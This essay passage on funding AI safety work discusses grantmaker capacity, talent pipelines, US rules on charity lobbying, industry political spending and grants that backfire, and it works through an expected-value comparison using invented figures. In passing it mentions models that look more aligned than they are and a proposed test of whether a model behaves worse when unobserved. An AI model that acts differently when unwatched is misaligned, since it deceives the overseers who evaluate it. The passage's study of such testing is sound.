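More money helps only if someone has time to decide where to send it. A grantmaker who left Coefficient Giving's governance team in early 2026 estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. If they direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million on average. This grantmaker regularly saw promising proposals fail or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them. Coefficient Giving paused its open call for governance proposals partly so that staff could spend more time creating projects themselves. It still names staff time as the main obstacle to doing more, and has started Project Tailwind to find and fund people who could start ambitious new organisations.

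Coefficient Giving's technical team tripled its staff in about a year, and its grants grew at almost the same rate. The team estimated that the good done per dollar stayed about the same. Under logarithmic returns, tripling a field's money should cut the value of the last dollar to a third. The team was judging its own grants, and AI progress had made research easier over the same period, but the result is also consistent with a backlog of good projects waiting to be assessed. If that backlog still exists, hiring another good grantmaker could do more than funding another project.

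Research groups can turn money into work fairly directly by raising salaries to compete with AI companies or renting more computing power. FAR.AI plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within about a year. It is also starting a team to develop methods governments could use to verify companies' safety claims.

The supply of mentors is harder to increase. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, grew out of a student project that received $250,000 in 2019. It took years to expand from five fellows in its first cohort to about 100 at a time, and it now accepts 4–7% of applicants. AI agents don't remove the limit on mentors, since they still need experienced people to choose the questions.

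On the governance side, GovAI almost doubled its spending in 2025, to $11.9 million. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its research team grew from 11 to 17, and its full-time staff from about 30 to 40. Part of the extra money went on fitting out a London office. GovAI received about 18,000 applications for its three-month fellowships and took 81 people (74 by another count in the same report), or fewer than one applicant in 200. A lack of interest therefore isn't holding the field back, though GovAI doesn't report how many of those it rejected were good enough to accept.

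About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year later. A donor can train people for government but can't create a post in a ministry, because that takes a public budget and an official who wants to fill it. GovAI describes expertise and staffing in government bodies as scarce. Lending people is a partial solution, and GovAI has supported secondments to Britain's technology ministry and to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. An official must still be willing to accept the help, so access can limit growth even when experts and money are available.

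A shortage of money may limit advocacy groups more than a shortage of skilled people. One British lobbyist with five or six years' experience and good government contacts reported finding only one or two AI safety jobs to apply for in up to a year of looking. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that with more money, these groups could hire people who already have the skills.

If takeoff lasted four months, GovAI would add two researchers at its 2025 hiring rate, and FAR.AI would add about five at its planned rate. In either field, money for hiring therefore has to arrive well before takeoff starts.

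### What American charity law leaves unfunded

Most American nonprofits that work on AI safety are 501(c)(3) organisations. Donors can deduct gifts to them from taxable income, but they may do only a limited amount of lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates for office. A 501(c)(4) organisation, whose main purpose must be social welfare, may lobby without limit and take some part in elections, but donors can't deduct their gifts.

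Private foundations face stricter rules. They can't pay for election campaigns, and if they give to a 501(c)(4) group for other purposes, they have to monitor how it spends the money. Many avoid such grants, as do most donor-advised funds, which hold money that donors have already deducted. Coefficient Giving gave $3 million to a 501(c)(4) group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, in 2024, but this appears to be an exception.

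Individual donors give up the tax deduction when they fund political work, which makes it more expensive for them. Under US rules that began in 2026, the first 0.5% of income given to charity earns no deduction, and the rest saves at most 35% in federal tax. An American with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a research charity therefore gets no deduction on the first $25,000 and saves $341,250 on the rest. The gift costs the donor $658,750, which could instead go to a lobbying group. Each lobbying dollar would have to do about 1.5 times as much good as a research dollar to be the better choice. Donors who give away less than 0.5% of their income get no deduction either way, so the difference doesn't affect them.

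The law on lobbying by charities affects some kinds of preparedness much more than others, because it defines lobbying as trying to influence legislation. A charity can train evaluators, run a crisis exercise or help an agency write an emergency plan without lobbying, but urging Congress to pass a bill that lets the agency halt a training run counts as lobbying. Money is therefore probably scarcest for winning new legal powers, and early warning and trained staff may not be enough without those powers.

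Legal status explains only part of the funding shortage. MIRI and PauseAI US, which organises protests, are both 501(c)(3)s, yet they do a lot of advocacy within the legal limits. In the discussion of the 2026 argument, a commenter said that such groups are also short of money, with the possible exception of MIRI, because most large funders dislike this kind of advocacy. Those funders would still not pay for it if the law changed.

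Available figures for political spending show how much more money the industry has. The super PACs in the table are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates.

| Spending | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Fees to federal lobbying firms for work on AI issues | Almost $92M | First three quarters of 2025 |
| Federal lobbying by the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund | $0.31M | 2025 |
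| Leading the Future, an industry-backed super PAC | Over $120M | By spring 2026 |
| Meta's super PACs supporting AI-friendly state candidates | $65M | Planned for 2026 |
| Anthropic's gift to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards | $20M | By spring 2026 |

The table measures the two sides only roughly. The lobbying fees cover every AI issue, not just opposition to safety rules, and the Action Fund is only one of several groups that lobby for such rules. Anthropic's gift shows that the industry is not united.

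Being heavily outspent does not in itself make the next dollar valuable. In a simple economic model of a contest, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If safety groups spend $1 million and their opponents spend $10 million, another $1 million raises the safety groups' chance from 9% to 17%. If the opponents spend $100 million, the same addition raises it from 1% to 2%, about an eighth of the gain.

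The model leaves out public opinion, which favours safety rules, and well-funded opponents do not always win as easily as they do in the model. Only a veto stopped SB 1047 in California. The GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers fill American orders before selling to countries such as China, passed the US Senate in October 2025 as part of a defence bill. But negotiators from the two chambers dropped it after Nvidia lobbied against it.

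Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, thinks elections offer better opportunities than lobbying. In *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, he estimates that some gifts to politicians and political committees do five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4) groups. Only citizens and permanent residents can make these political gifts, the law caps gifts to candidates, and the donor's name becomes public. The estimate is his own judgement, and many of the opportunities he had in mind probably ended with the November elections.

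### Grants that backfire

The usual example of alignment research that may have sped up AI development is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano helped to invent it. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, Dickens suggests that the technique makes models look more aligned than they are. He thinks that without it, companies might have developed language models more cautiously for fear of embarrassing answers. Nobody has measured whether, or by how much, the technique sped up development.

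Funding an AI company directly carries a similar risk. After Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million, OpenAI led the race for more capable models. The grant was tiny compared with what the company later raised, so it may have made little difference to the pace. One reader of Dickens's post argued that if nobody worried about alignment had founded an AI company, others would have built similar systems one to five years later, and their companies might have had no alignment teams. The reader was unsure whether the extra years would have been worth it.

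Warnings about AI can backfire too. Dickens writes in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) that MIRI's efforts to raise concern appear to have helped motivate Sam Altman to start OpenAI. He doesn't blame MIRI, because he thinks nobody could have predicted this, but he advises advocates to stress that AI is dangerous, not just important.

Careless campaigns can also damage advocates' credibility. A reader of the 2024 post objected to a protest that year against OpenAI "working with the Pentagon". The reader said that the work consisted of open-source cybersecurity tools and talks about preventing suicide among veterans, and that some participants felt deceived when they found out. Dickens agreed that the message was misleading but did not think the mistake was serious.

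Bad laws may last longer than bad publicity. Dickens accepts that rules to slow AI might be nearly impossible to lift even after researchers solve alignment. He notes that heavy regulation essentially stopped the United States from developing nuclear power in the 1990s. He considers the risk worth taking, and worries less about laws that are too weak, because legislatures can strengthen them. In a brief review of historical examples, he found that weak rules led to stronger ones more often than not. But strengthening a law takes years, and if a fast takeoff began soon after a weak law passed, the legislature might not have time to improve it. The weak law could also have used up the political attention that a better one needed.

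### Choosing between two grants

Suppose an American foundation has $2 million and expects a fast takeoff in about two years. A university group wants to develop a test for whether a model behaves worse when it believes nobody is watching. A nonprofit wants to train a standby team for an agency that has the legal power to stop a training run but can't tell whether a company has obeyed. The table uses invented numbers and measures benefit and harm in the same units.

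| Question | Alignment test | Standby team |
|---|---|---|
| How much good would it do if it were ready in time? | 10 | 6 |
| How likely is the recipient to hire the right people and finish in time? | 90% | 50% |
| How much harm should the foundation expect? | 1 | 0.5 |
| How likely is a company or government to pay for it anyway? | 60% | 20% |
| Can the foundation legally pay for it? | Yes | Yes |
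| **Expected value of the grant** | **3.2** | **2.0** |

The test has an expected benefit of 9 and a harm of 1, for a net value of 8. There is only a 40% chance that nobody else would pay for it, so the expected value of funding it is 3.2. The standby team has a benefit of 3, a harm of 0.5 and an 80% chance that nobody else would pay, so the expected value of funding it is 2.0.

The test is the better grant unless the chance that a company would fund it exceeds 75%. Before deciding, the foundation should therefore ask AI companies what they already plan to fund, and ask the nonprofit whom it has recruited. If enough evaluators had already agreed to join to raise the team's chance of being ready from 50% to 75%, the two grants would be equally good.

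If the agency did not yet have the power to stop a training run, somebody would have to persuade Congress to grant it, and the foundation could not earmark money for that lobbying. If other donors had a 30% chance of funding a successful campaign in time, the standby team's expected benefit would fall from 3 to 0.9. After allowing for harm and replacement, the grant would be worth 0.32, a tenth as much as the alignment test.
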